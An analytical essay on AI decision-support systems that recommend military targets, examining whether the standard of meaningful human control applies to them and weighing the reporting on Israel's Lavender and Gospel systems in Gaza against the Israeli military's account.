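# Human control standards and AI systems that recommend military targets

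## Targeting, decision-support systems and the standard of human control

An AI decision-support system is software that uses artificial intelligence to describe a situation, predict how it will develop or recommend what to do, while leaving the formal decision to a person. Armed forces use such software for supply, maintenance and forecasting, and more recently for targeting, which means choosing whom and what to attack. A few systems dominate the public debate. Lavender, an Israeli system, reportedly scores people in Gaza by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Gospel, also Israeli, reportedly combines intelligence from many sources and recommends targets. The American Maven Smart System combines sensor feeds and other data on a shared display and marks possible targets. Outsiders know less about all of these systems than the amount of commentary suggests. Nadibaidze, Bode and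 Zhang (2024) warn in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* that it is often hard to determine which technologies a system contains or what part it played in a particular strike.

"Meaningful human control" is the requirement that humans, not machines, effectively decide on the use of force, with enough information, time and authority to do so. Campaigners proposed the phrase in 2013 to address weapons that can pick a target and fire without anyone approving the shot. When a decision-support system recommends a target, a person still approves the shot, and it is disputed whether the standard applies to that approval.

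### One target through the cycle

Military doctrines divide targeting into phases differently. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several of them into a targeting cycle of four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, executing the mission, and assessing the result. In practice the phases overlap and loop back. Soldiers also use the narrower term "kill chain" for the steps from detecting a possible target to striking it and assessing the result.

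Suppose a force is taking rocket fire from a town, and a man in that town owns a mobile phone.

In the first phase, before the targeting staff know of the man, a commander decides to stop the rocket fire and attack the launch crews. Software contributes little to this decision. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support for setting such high-level goals is still mostly an aspiration, though wargaming software may shape them indirectly.

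He appears in the second phase. The staff hold phone records, drone footage and intercepted calls, far more than analysts could read. A system can describe this material, for instance by filtering it and flagging that his phone was near two launch sites. It can predict, for instance by estimating where the crews will move next. It can also recommend. If his movements and contacts correlate with those of people already under suspicion and his score passes a threshold, the system lists him as a possible target, which is called a nomination. A system may do one or all of these, and other software may be used at the same stage. Blanchard and Bruun mention an American start-up that has advertised a chatbot to help choose the munition for a target, and commentators who hope AI can improve estimates of the harm to civilians nearby.

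The nomination then goes to a reviewer, the person or team who approves or rejects it. The reviewer works under international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at combatants and military objectives. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take practicable steps to verify the target and spare civilians. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) states in its *Frequently asked questions* on military AI that humans remain legally responsible for these decisions whatever technology they use.

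Someone therefore has to find out whether the man with the phone fires rockets or sells bread to the people who do, and who else sleeps in his house. A correlation between phone records is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't establish either fact.

If the reviewer approves, the cycle moves to execution, and the force has to find him, which software can also help with. Israel's "Where's Daddy?" system reportedly uses phone location data to alert operators when a person they have already chosen reaches a given place. An aircraft then drops the bomb. In the last phase, software can estimate the damage by comparing images from before and after the strike. The images may confirm that the house was destroyed without establishing who the man was.

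The reviewer became involved fairly late. Before anyone read the man's name, software had already selected him, rather than a neighbour, for review.

Computers did some of this work long before the current wave of AI. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Such a program follows fixed rules and always returns the same answer for the same input, so an officer who doubts the answer can redo the calculation. Machine-learning systems instead extract statistical patterns from large datasets, and how they get from input to output is often hard to follow. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that the software strengthens the human role. They keep the term because it is widely used.

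### Executing a decision and shaping one

If the force instead sends a drone over the town with instructions to attack any vehicle that matches the profile of a rocket launcher, someone has chosen the profile, the area and the hours, but no one approves the particular vehicle. The drone is then an autonomous weapon system, meaning a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention.

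Official definitions stay close to that wording. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, sets out the US version, which classifies weapons by the operator's role rather than the machine's sophistication. A weapon that selects and engages targets unaided has the human "out of the loop", or "on the loop" if an operator can monitor and halt it. A semi-autonomous weapon, with the human "in the loop", engages only targets that a human operator has selected. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a working draft by government experts who meet under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, adds that a weapon can still count as autonomous when a human has set the parameters of the target. An autonomous weapon does not need AI, and some classifications include landmines.

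Blanchard and Bruun compare autonomous weapons and decision-support systems by where each operates in the targeting cycle and what it does there. Autonomous weapons operate only in the mission execution phase, where they carry out a decision that people made earlier in general terms ("vehicles of this type, in this area"). Decision-support systems can be used in every phase. They affect what people see and which possible targets get attention, but they don't execute anything, and a person then makes the decision about a specific target.

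If the drone mistakes a farm truck for a rocket launcher, it attacks the truck unless something stops it, which Blanchard and Bruun call a direct risk. If a decision-support system wrongly lists the man with the phone, nothing happens to him until a person believes the listing and acts on it, so the risk is "in principle" indirect. To reduce the risk from autonomous weapons, planners restrict target types, area and duration beforehand, or build in a way to call the weapon off. For decision support, safety depends on whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the system's output.

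A decision-support system is safer than an autonomous weapon only if the person who receives its recommendations checks them, and Blanchard and Bruun describe two pressures against checking. One is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. The other is speed, since armed forces buy these systems partly to decide faster, and faster decisions leave less time to learn more about a target or to discover that civilians are present. At worst, they argue, the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends, and the system becomes, in effect, an autonomous weapon.

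They also point out that the software can distort a decision even when it works as designed. Its purpose is to simplify the picture of the battlefield by removing clutter, and what the designer considers clutter may include something the reviewer needed to know.

This argument draws on the literature and on consultations with experts. It shows how an indirect risk could become a nearly direct one, but it does not measure how often that happens with real reviewers.

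The same hardware can fall on either side of the line between the two kinds of system. The American Patriot air-defence missile system has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage a target that the system has detected and selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages the target independently. Some experimental programmes connect decision-support software to fire control, so that the AI can automatically point a weapon at a target for the user. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can decide which category a system falls into, at least during mission execution. That seems right, and it makes the label a poor guide to how much a human decides.

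### Where meaningful human control came from

The phrase took shape in an argument about British policy. In 2013 the UK government told parliament that its weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note had described a drone that looks for a type of target and reports to a supervisor, who authorises the attack. The note said it would be "only a small technical step" to let the drone fire based on its own sensors. The ministry thought this could be entirely legal if the controlling system assessed the legal principles properly.

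*Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British NGO that works on weapons law, focused on the gap between the two statements. Some human always sets some parameters for a weapon, so a promise of "human control" alone excludes almost nothing. The NGO asked for meaningful human control over individual attacks and listed its minimum requirements. The operator and those who plan the attack need adequate information about the target area, the mission objectives, the weapon's likely effects and why any specific object "has been suggested as a target". A human must take a positive action to start the attack. The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

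The paper also argued that a machine can't simply take over the legal assessment, because proportionality has no formula and nobody can explain where the tipping point between civilian harm and military advantage lies. It said that finding this point takes a moral judgement by someone who is free to get it wrong and can answer for it.

As the phrase "meaningful human control" spread, people soon dropped the qualifier "over individual attacks". *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), noted the omission and said that the shortened phrase could mean control over weapon systems, their critical functions or individual attacks. These are quite different demands, since a commander might understand a system thoroughly, have tested it and be able to switch it off, but still know almost nothing about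 the house it is about to hit.

The fullest early account is *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats by Roff and Moyes (2016). It starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", is not exercising control in any substantive sense.

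The paper then sets out what control over any technology involves, and its list is still more or less the standard one. Users need to understand what they are trying to achieve, how the technology works and the setting in which it will operate, which requires the technology to be predictable, reliable and transparent. They must act while the information they rely on is still relevant. If the reviewer's information about who is at home dates from yesterday, for example, the approval comes too late to be informed. Users must also have a way to intervene, and identifiable people must be accountable for both action and inaction.

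Roff and Moyes place this control at the tactical level, where someone has to make a legal judgement about a particular attack. A general's standing order can't replace that judgement. They infer this from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take care to spare civilians. The inference is reasonable, but they acknowledge that the law does not define in practical terms where one attack ends and the next begins. They also acknowledge that the word "meaningful" is mostly a placeholder until governments agree on how much understanding, time and accountability is enough, which Roff and Moyes consider a political choice.

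The US directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and last updated in January 2023, instead requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible and can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and even the function within one weapon. Judgement here means broader human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control. The directive also asks for training and for interfaces that trained operators can readily understand, which partly overlaps with the NGO's demand for information, but it sets no minimum for what a person must know about a particular target.

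UN negotiators combined the two vocabularies. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" through measures including limits on target types, duration, area and number of engagements. It also calls on states to mitigate automation bias as far as possible. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats this formula and "meaningful human control" as interchangeable. It expresses more concern about the removal of an earlier draft's call for a weapon's effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to those responsible for using it.

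The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey stated its understanding that the references to control and human judgement create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law and do not require constant direct human control over a weapon at every phase of its use.

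## Whether the standard covers systems that only recommend

No treaty yet requires meaningful human control by that name, over autonomous weapons or anything else. States could have started writing one in November 2026, at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in Geneva. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and that states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status are uncertain.

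People who ask whether the standard covers systems that recommend targets may be asking whether governments' existing definitions and commitments apply to such systems, or whether they should. It is easy to answer one question with an argument about the other.

### The argument from definition

*Filling the Empty Box*, a paper for the European Society of International Law, points out that the US Defense Department and the ICRC both call a weapon autonomous only if it acts without human intervention. A system that needs a person's approval for every strike doesn't meet that condition. The ICRC itself concludes that a decision-support system is not an autonomous weapon where a human makes the decision, even if the system feeds information to a weapon.

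Nadibaidze explains in *Do AI Decision Support Systems 'Support' Humans in Military Decision-Making* that decision support is not a formal topic in the UN talks on autonomous weapons because, in theory, humans make the targeting decisions. Frank Whitworth, then director of the American intelligence agency that ran Maven, called the system a "tool for decision-making, not a decision-maker".

How a system is classified could determine whether it is banned. The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. For decision-support systems, it has issued 16 preliminary recommendations on matters such as testing, training and users' ability to challenge the software's output. If states adopted all of this, they would prohibit a drone that picks out a man by his profile and fires at him, but a program that puts the same man on a list for approval would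 remain lawful, with advice on how to use it well.

Under current definitions, a system that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon. That would make the standard irrelevant to it only if the standard applied to autonomous weapons alone, and the standard was not written that way. *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, by Amoroso and Tamburrini, describes the watchword of the debate as human control over all weapons systems, "including autonomous ones". The British doctrine note that prompted the NGO Article 36 to coin the phrase "meaningful human control" described a drone that needed a supervisor's permission.

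The American directive is similar in this respect. *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (Ekelhof, 2018) quotes the directive's sentence on human judgement, which covers "autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems". A human operator selects the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon, so the US government already requires human judgement over some systems in which a human makes that decision.

These texts all refer to weapons, though, and a program that compiles a list is arguably not a weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, from which the NGO takes its name, obliges states to review whether new weapons, means and methods of warfare are lawful. Blanchard and Bruun report that the extent to which this duty covers decision-support software is unclear. The ICRC holds that software built into a weapon platform is a "means" of warfare and that software which influences how forces use weapons is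 a "method", so both need a review. States have not yet addressed the question systematically.

### The argument from function

The alternative is to ask who effectively chooses the target. Under the definition, the Patriot battery in Blanchard and Bruun's example changes legal category when someone switches it from manual to "auto-fire" mode, even though the system detects and selects the target in both modes. In manual mode a person can refuse, but that is valuable only if the person has some grounds for refusing.

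Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, draws on a study of air-defence systems that included the shooting-down of three airliners and two friendly-fire incidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Automation had turned the operators from active controllers into passive supervisors. They had little to do until the system prompted them, and then often had only a couple of seconds to decide. They also had trouble following what the system was doing. All of these systems had a human "in" or "on" the loop, and Bode concludes that a human presence does not guarantee control of any quality.

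This is good evidence that a person can formally make a decision while exercising little judgment. It is weaker evidence about software that helps compile a target list days before an attack. Operators have seconds to respond to an incoming missile, while someone reviewing a nominated target could in principle take an afternoon. Blanchard and Bruun also limit their point about shifting categories mainly to mission execution. Whether reviewers in Gaza used the time they had, and whether the systems there were effectively autonomous, are factual questions about those operations.

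It is also hard to say where the functional argument stops. Software that merges sensor feeds into one picture influences whoever looks at it, but Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) observe in *Meaningful Human Command* that one could say the same of every piece of information a person assesses. If influence were enough for the standard to apply, it would also cover sources of information such as maps.

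*Decision-Support Systems and Human-Machine Interaction* (Woodcock, 2023) records a partial answer from Gregor Pavlin, a scientist at the defence company Thales, at a 2023 panel on decision support in The Hague. He said that when software detects an object in a satellite image, the finding passes through several people who can catch a mistake, but when software suggests what to do, there is much less of a human buffer. This difference is a matter of degree, and the most practical cutoff is probably Blanchard and Bruun's condition that users can challenge, correct or disregard the output. A system that meets this condition is a tool, while one that doesn't is selecting the target, even if it is called decision support.

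### Proposals to replace the concept

Some researchers think "control" is the wrong word for how a reviewer deals with a recommendation. Klaudia Klonowska, a researcher in international law at the Asser Institute, argued on the same Hague panel that the word implies the human stands above the machine and can direct its algorithmic processes. It also implies that the human judges independently, although in practice nobody can separate the machine's influence on a decision from the person's own. Her third objection was that people tend to treat control as a yes-or-no question, when a reviewer with five hours will work with the software quite differently from a reviewer with one. Klonowska would instead study human-machine interaction, meaning how a person and a system work together in a particular setting.

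Her second point is hard to dispute. Once a reviewer has read that the man with the phone was near two launch sites, no one can know what the reviewer would have thought of him without that information.

But "interaction" doesn't set a requirement that an army could fail to meet. A reviewer who approves every nomination within seconds is still interacting with the system, and calling that interaction bad requires a criterion. The obvious criteria are enough information, enough time and a real ability to say no, which are also the elements of meaningful human control. On the panel, Neil Davison of the ICRC defended the older vocabulary of human control because it is anchored in legal obligations. He said that software that detects a weapon in someone's hands supplies a technical proxy, and that a human still has to judge whether it is lawful to attack that person at that moment. Bode would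 keep human control as the requirement and use research on interaction to find out what it takes to meet it, which seems the most sensible position.

In the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025), Anna Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, objects to looking for control at a fixed point. She argues that the relationship between people and these systems is distributed and dynamic, running from the decision to invest in one system rather than another, through development and deployment, to evaluation after use. Her example is software that tries to identify threats by how people walk. A civilian with a disability may move in ways that the training data did not include, so the software flags that person. A reviewer who shares the developers' assumptions about what a threat looks like will not notice the mistake.

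In that case the important mistake happened when someone assembled the data, perhaps years earlier, and a careful reviewer might still miss it. A standard applied only at the moment of approval would miss it too. That doesn't mean control by designers and planners can replace control by the reviewer. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) make this objection to the Dutch "wider loop" proposal, under which commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan, and call it overly permissive. *Operationalising human control*, a Grounded Curiosity article on limits for autonomous weapons, makes the same objection on the grounds that the law requires context-specific judgements, so human input in earlier phases cannot substitute for the user's control during a specific attack. Greipl identifies more people who need to meet the standard, in addition to the reviewer.

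Hepworth and colleagues would replace control with "meaningful human command". They borrow from mission command, the practice in many Western armies of telling subordinates what to achieve and why, and leaving them to work out how. A commander would likewise give a machine an intent and some limits, and the machine would act freely within them.

In Hepworth and colleagues' fictional worked example, a driverless vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. The commander picks one of three routes and tells the vehicle to report any deviation that adds more than 5 per cent to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but its message doesn't get through, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander approves afterwards, and Hepworth and colleagues treat the episode as a success for delegated initiative.

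Leaving the "how" to the machine is probably right for an ambulance, but it is much less attractive for a list of people to attack. In the town under rocket fire, the commander's intent is to stop the rockets, and the "how" would include which men to kill. Hepworth and colleagues point out that an enemy can jam the link to a distant robot, which makes continuous control impractical, but this problem doesn't arise for a person who has the nomination in front of them. Their argument about speed still applies, since human checks slow down decisions that armed forces want to make faster than their opponents. They would also place accountability with the military unit as a whole, through its training, doctrine and norms, rather than rely on an individual's capacity to understand and override the machine. That is coherent for a team that moves casualties, but when a unit has attacked the wrong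 house, it leaves open who in the unit has to explain the choice.

### The pilot who cannot see the target

The positions so far mostly assume that people control their attacks when no AI is involved. Merel Ekelhof, a legal scholar who spoke with more than fifty targeting practitioners and took part in courses and exercises, doubts that the person who releases the weapon has that control.

*Autonomous weapons* (2018), a post on the ICRC's blog, describes a routine mission in which an F-16 pilot has to bomb a military compound at night, under cloud and in heavy rain, with GPS-guided bombs. The pilot receives a package with a description of the compound, its coordinates, an estimate of the expected civilian harm and a recommendation on weapons. The pilot will typically not see the target because of the weather. The pilot loads the coordinates, flies within range and presses the release switch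 when the bomb's computer suggests. The pilot does not gather intelligence about the compound or analyse whether the attack is legal at any point in the mission.

The pilot's role is uncomfortably close to that of a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts them, and Article 36 said that such a person was not in control. Ekelhof notes that one can argue either way about whether the pilot is in control, since the pilot does expect a particular effect on a known target.

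Commanders also depend on other people's work, which they could not fully redo before approving a target. In the NATO process that Ekelhof describes, staff analyse how the enemy's forces or infrastructure fit together, which can take many months. They vet the intelligence on each target and check whether attacking it would be lawful and serve the campaign's objectives. A board that usually includes legal and political advisers then presents the targets to the commander, who approves, rejects or suspends each one.

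If pilots and commanders may act on work they can't check, it is fair to ask why a reviewer may not act on a target nominated by software. Jurriaan van Diggelen, another member of the Hague panel, compared an AI system to a new employee who earns more autonomy by doing assignments well. By that analogy, the standard requires more of software than people usually require of staff.

Part of the reply is that a program can apply a wrong assumption, such as that shopkeepers are fighters, to a whole population overnight, while an analyst would make the same mistake one file at a time. The ICRC warns that decision-support systems can amplify the speed and scale of errors. Still, people can spread a bad rule widely without software. Davison mentioned the practice of targeting men of a certain age who carry weapons in a certain area, which is not a lawful basis for an attack, and said that an algorithm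 that learned it would encode the unlawful practice. Scale is a good reason for more checking, but it doesn't show that software and staff are fundamentally different.

Opacity comes closer to distinguishing these systems from human analysts. Blanchard and Bruun note that it can be difficult to explain why a system made a particular recommendation. Human analysts are also opaque and can be wrong about their own reasons, but a colleague can question them, ask what evidence would change their conclusion, and review the same file independently. This difference applies only to some software. Ekelhof points out that armed forces already use automated tools to estimate a weapon's effects and the likely collateral damage, and where such a tool follows fixed rules, an officer can retrace the calculation. Opacity therefore justifies stricter requirements for systems whose recommendations nobody can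 trace, whatever their label.

The most important difference is whether anyone in the chain can answer for the reasoning. The F-16 pilot can't explain why the compound is a military objective, but other people can. Analysts assembled the evidence, staff vetted it, a legal adviser reviewed it and a commander approved the target. If the compound turns out to be a school, investigators can ask each of them what they knew. The pilot's trust is reasonable because those people did their work. Now suppose software does the analysis, staff vet each name only by confirming that the software listed it, and the reviewer approves the name because it passed vetting. Everyone in this chain relies on someone else's check, and the only reasoning behind those checks is the software's score.

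A defender of the software can argue that tested accuracy can substitute for reasons. If a program made fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaced, it would be odd to prefer the analysts because they could explain theirs. The strength of this argument depends on what the human is there to do. Bode lists several proposed purposes, including correcting errors, slowing the process down, keeping someone accountable and protecting human dignity. Good test results help with errors, but they don't show whether the man with the phone fires rockets, because an error rate describes the whole list he is on. Blanchard and Bruun report that the ICRC and other experts read humanitarian law as requiring judgements specific to the context. If that reading is right, an error rate can inform the judgement about him but can't replace it.

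Ekelhof concludes that control is spread over many people in the targeting process, and that the debate has focused on the weapon and neglected the target list. Some practitioners estimate that 85 to 90 per cent of targeting is intelligence work. Ekelhof doesn't use the F-16 to excuse software, and she thinks technologies that affect which targets reach the approved list, or what data people see, can be as influential as weapons that fire by themselves, and possibly more so.

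She also explains why armed forces want such software. In the Balkans, in Libya and at the start of the campaign against Islamic State, NATO members learned that they could easily run out of prepared targets within days or weeks. More staff would not be enough to close the gap, so they turned to automation. The pressure to prepare more targets therefore falls on the steps that made the pilot's trust reasonable.

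### Whether a wider standard would be a weaker one

Nicole van Rooijen, who directs the campaign Stop Killer Robots, already stretched the term "autonomous weapons" after the November conference, when she spoke of "autonomous weapons technology, including AI in the targeting cycle". Much of the AI in the targeting cycle is not part of an autonomous weapon. The ICRC (2026) is more careful, listing the integration of AI into targeting processes among the trends that heighten concern about losing human control without calling the resulting systems autonomous weapons.

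The UN expert group's mandate covers emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun warn that if diplomats followed the looser usage and brought decision support into those talks, they could either discuss only the few systems that most resemble weapons or widen the agenda until the discussion became superficial or took a great deal of time. Separate talks risk producing two contradictory sets of rules for overlapping systems. But the expert group works by consensus and could not agree on the word "negotiate" for autonomous weapons, so it has little capacity to take on more.

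The concept itself could also weaken if governments accept that a target list is under meaningful human control because developers, planners, lawyers and a reviewer each controlled some part of the process. They could then say the same of a drone that attacks any vehicle matching a profile, since someone chose the profile, the area and the hours. This is the "wider loop" again, and Bode's history suggests that the worry is realistic. Over decades of designing and using automated systems, states have come to treat a reduced form of human control as appropriate, without anyone intending to lower the standard.

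The danger comes from extending that version of the standard. Article 36 originally demanded control over individual attacks. Applying that demand to a reviewer would not justify the drone, because nobody approves the particular vehicle it hits. Leaving decision support out, however, would open a gap in any future rule on autonomous weapons. An army that could not lawfully field the drone could add an operator who approves whatever it finds, and the drone would by definition no longer be an autonomous weapon.

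The existing commitments on autonomous weapons therefore don't cover systems that only recommend targets, unless the human decision has become a formality and one accepts the functional reading. There is still a strong case for applying the same requirements for information, time and authority when a person approves a recommended target. States could do that without calling the software a weapon or adding it to the agenda in Geneva.

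## Israel's Lavender and Gospel: what human approval consisted of

The best-known evidence that human approval can become a formality comes from Gaza, mostly from anonymous witnesses. +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, published two investigations with its sister publication Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), which covers Gospel, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war and had first-hand experience of AI-generated targets. The Washington Post published its own investigation in December 2024, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, and the NZ Herald reprinted it.

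The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny the central allegations. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, points out that nobody can fully check the reports unless the IDF gives access to its systems.

### What each system does

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. The Washington Post describes it as a group of hundreds of predictive algorithms that analysts can query. The algorithms use intercepted communications, satellite images and social networks. One searched satellite photographs for a type of fabric that Hamas used to hide its digging when it buried rockets. According to +972 Magazine's sources, Gospel also recommended attacks on private homes where suspected members of Hamas or Islamic Jihad lived.

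Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, described the system's speed to the Israeli outlet Ynet. He said the army used to create 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that in the 2021 war "the machine" produced 100 a day.

Lavender's scores run from 1 to 100, and the sources said almost everyone in Gaza had one. The armed groups are the military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. The phone-tracking system, "Where's Daddy?", often monitored the family home, but it doesn't score or choose anyone.

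### From a score to a strike

The developers trained Lavender on data about known operatives, and the software searched the rest of the population for people with similar characteristics. A person's score could rise because he was in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changed phones and addresses. A source who had worked with the data science team told +972 Magazine that the training data included civil defence workers and other employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He worried that this made the software more likely to pick out civilians who communicate in similar ways.

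Officers then set a threshold. B., a senior officer who gave the most detailed account of the approval step, said that they attacked at a lower threshold on days without enough targets because their superiors were shouting for more. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the list began to include police officers and civil defence staff.

In earlier wars, an officer who wanted to target a man in his home had to cross-check the evidence that the man was a senior member of Hamas's military wing, a process the army calls "incrimination". About two weeks into this war, the sources said, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why the software had listed someone or examining the raw intelligence. For supposed junior militants, the reviewer only had to confirm that the target was a man, on the assumption that the armed wings have no women.

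B. said that telling a male voice from a female one doesn't take long. He spent about 20 seconds on each name, checked dozens a day and felt he had "zero added value as a human".

This check could reveal that a woman was carrying a listed man's phone, but it could not detect what B. described as the most common mistake, in which a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or some other man. It also could not detect that the software had confused a man with an operative who had the same name and nickname.

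Officers copied approved names into tracking systems such as "Where's Daddy?". One source said he once added about 1,200 people on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had dropped. When the software registered someone at home, a targeting officer marked the house for bombing. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior targets, to save the expensive ones. So the army left a junior target alone if he lived in a high-rise, where a more precise bomb would have been necessary.

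Before a strike, officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit. One source put the limit at 20 for each junior target and another at 15. B. said it was 15 in the first week, then fell to five, and later rose again. The sources said the army authorised more than 100 civilian deaths for a few senior commanders. Sometimes the target had left by the time the bomb fell, and nobody had checked in real time whether he was still there.

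### How well the figures hold up

Four of the six sources put the number of people listed at 37,000. B. called this the peak and said the number changed constantly with the threshold. The figure is not a count of people the army attacked. The IDF said it struck 15,000 targets of all kinds in the first 35 days, so fewer than half the people on a list of that size could have been separate targets by then. The IDF spokesperson denied that such a kill list existed.

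The 20-second figure comes from one person, B., who was describing his own routine at one stage of the process. He said that permission to bomb still depended on a check of the expected civilian harm. A follow-up article in +972 Magazine nevertheless attributes the figure to "intelligence officers" and applies it to the approval of whole strikes. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a comparison of the two sides' accounts on the international law blog Opinio Juris, also treats it as general practice among analysts.

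The Washington Post reports a much wider range, saying that vetting a recommendation from Gospel or Lavender could take from three minutes to five hours. Two people said that officers at first needed two pieces of human-derived intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that some poorly trained troops attacked people without any corroboration. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

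That last statement matters most because it supports +972 Magazine's central claim from separate reporting. But both outlets keep their sources anonymous, so some of the witnesses may be the same people. Together, the two investigations suggest that vetting varied widely between units and weeks, and they don't establish 20 seconds as the norm.

The 10 per cent error rate reportedly comes from the army's own test, in which intelligence staff manually checked several hundred randomly chosen Lavender targets and judged 90 per cent of them correct. The army has not published the test. It is also unclear what "correct" meant, since the article refers in one place to affiliation with Hamas and in another to membership of its military wing. Hamas also ran ministries and a police force, so a man could be affiliated with it and still be a civilian. An error rate measured at one threshold is also a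 poor guide to the rate on days when officers used a lower one. The National's *Data-driven deaths* (2025) reports that target officers apparently accepted a probability of 80 per cent, which may be the score they required rather than a measured accuracy.

The limits on civilian deaths have the broadest support from sources. The Washington Post cites numerous soldiers' testimonies, collected by the Israeli organisation Breaking the Silence, that put the limit at about 15 civilian deaths for one low-level Hamas member. It also cites a New York Times report that put the limit at 20. Tal Mimran, a former IDF legal adviser who spoke on the record, said that in 2014 the army accepted one civilian death for a high-level target.

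The sources place the sweeping approval of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and one said that it took a few weeks for everyone Lavender had marked to go into the tracking systems. But E., another officer, said that the mass bombing of junior militants took place only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. If E. is right, much of that bombing came before the approval that is supposed to have made it possible. The officers may have served in different places or misremembered, but this discrepancy leaves open how long the male-only check was in force and how many strikes followed from it.

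### The military's account

The IDF (2024) gives its fullest explanation in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated in October 2026. It calls both tools aids for intelligence analysts and says neither selects targets.

By this account, Gospel combines data from separate sources and suggests physical objects that an analyst might look into because they are more likely to have a military connection. The analyst must independently examine the basis for each suggestion and consult further sources where relevant. Lavender is a "general-purpose database" that organises and cross-references existing intelligence about members of armed groups. The IDF says that it regularly updates the database and verifies the data. It also says that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army may attack, and that a person's inclusion cannot be the only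 ground for targeting him.

The tools are used early in the process, and several people are supposed to act after them. A trained analyst identifies the target, and an authorised intelligence officer approves the identification. A separate operational commander then decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. IDF procedures require precautions and a separate assessment of civilian harm for every strike, so a blanket limit for a whole category of targets would violate them. According to the Washington Post's sources, a senior officer and a military lawyer also had to validate a target before it entered the army's target bank.

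The IDF also argues that the tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error. In a statement the Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it rejected outright the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

Opinio Juris finds the two accounts partly compatible. Both describe software that brings data together for analysts, but they differ on whether anyone did a proper second analysis before the target went to the people who handle the strike. Much of the IDF's account concerns what its procedures require, and that part could be accurate even if some officers did not follow them. But the accounts also conflict about the rules, because the sources say the army officially authorised the shortcut.

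In its statement to the Guardian, the IDF said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. That is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, described a tool that rates people by their resemblance to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said, adding that people make the final decisions. Either the army had stopped using that tool or the denial was wrong.

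Former senior officials told the Washington Post that reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a finding came from an algorithm or from human sources, and one doubted that the people who prepared the reports always knew. A commander who does not know that software generated a target has no reason to examine it more closely than any other, even if everyone follows the procedure.

### Human Rights Watch's study and later disclosures

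Human Rights Watch (2024) studied four tools: Gospel, Lavender, "Where's Daddy?" and a system that used phone locations to monitor the evacuation of northern Gaza. Its researchers worked from official statements, press reports and interviews. They also found data that the IDF had posted, apparently by mistake, in the source code of its evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census.

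Human Rights Watch concluded that phone data of this kind is too imprecise to show how many civilians are in an area, particularly after Israel cut the power lines and people struggled to charge their phones. An area full of dead phones looks empty, so a commander may decide that it is safe to attack.

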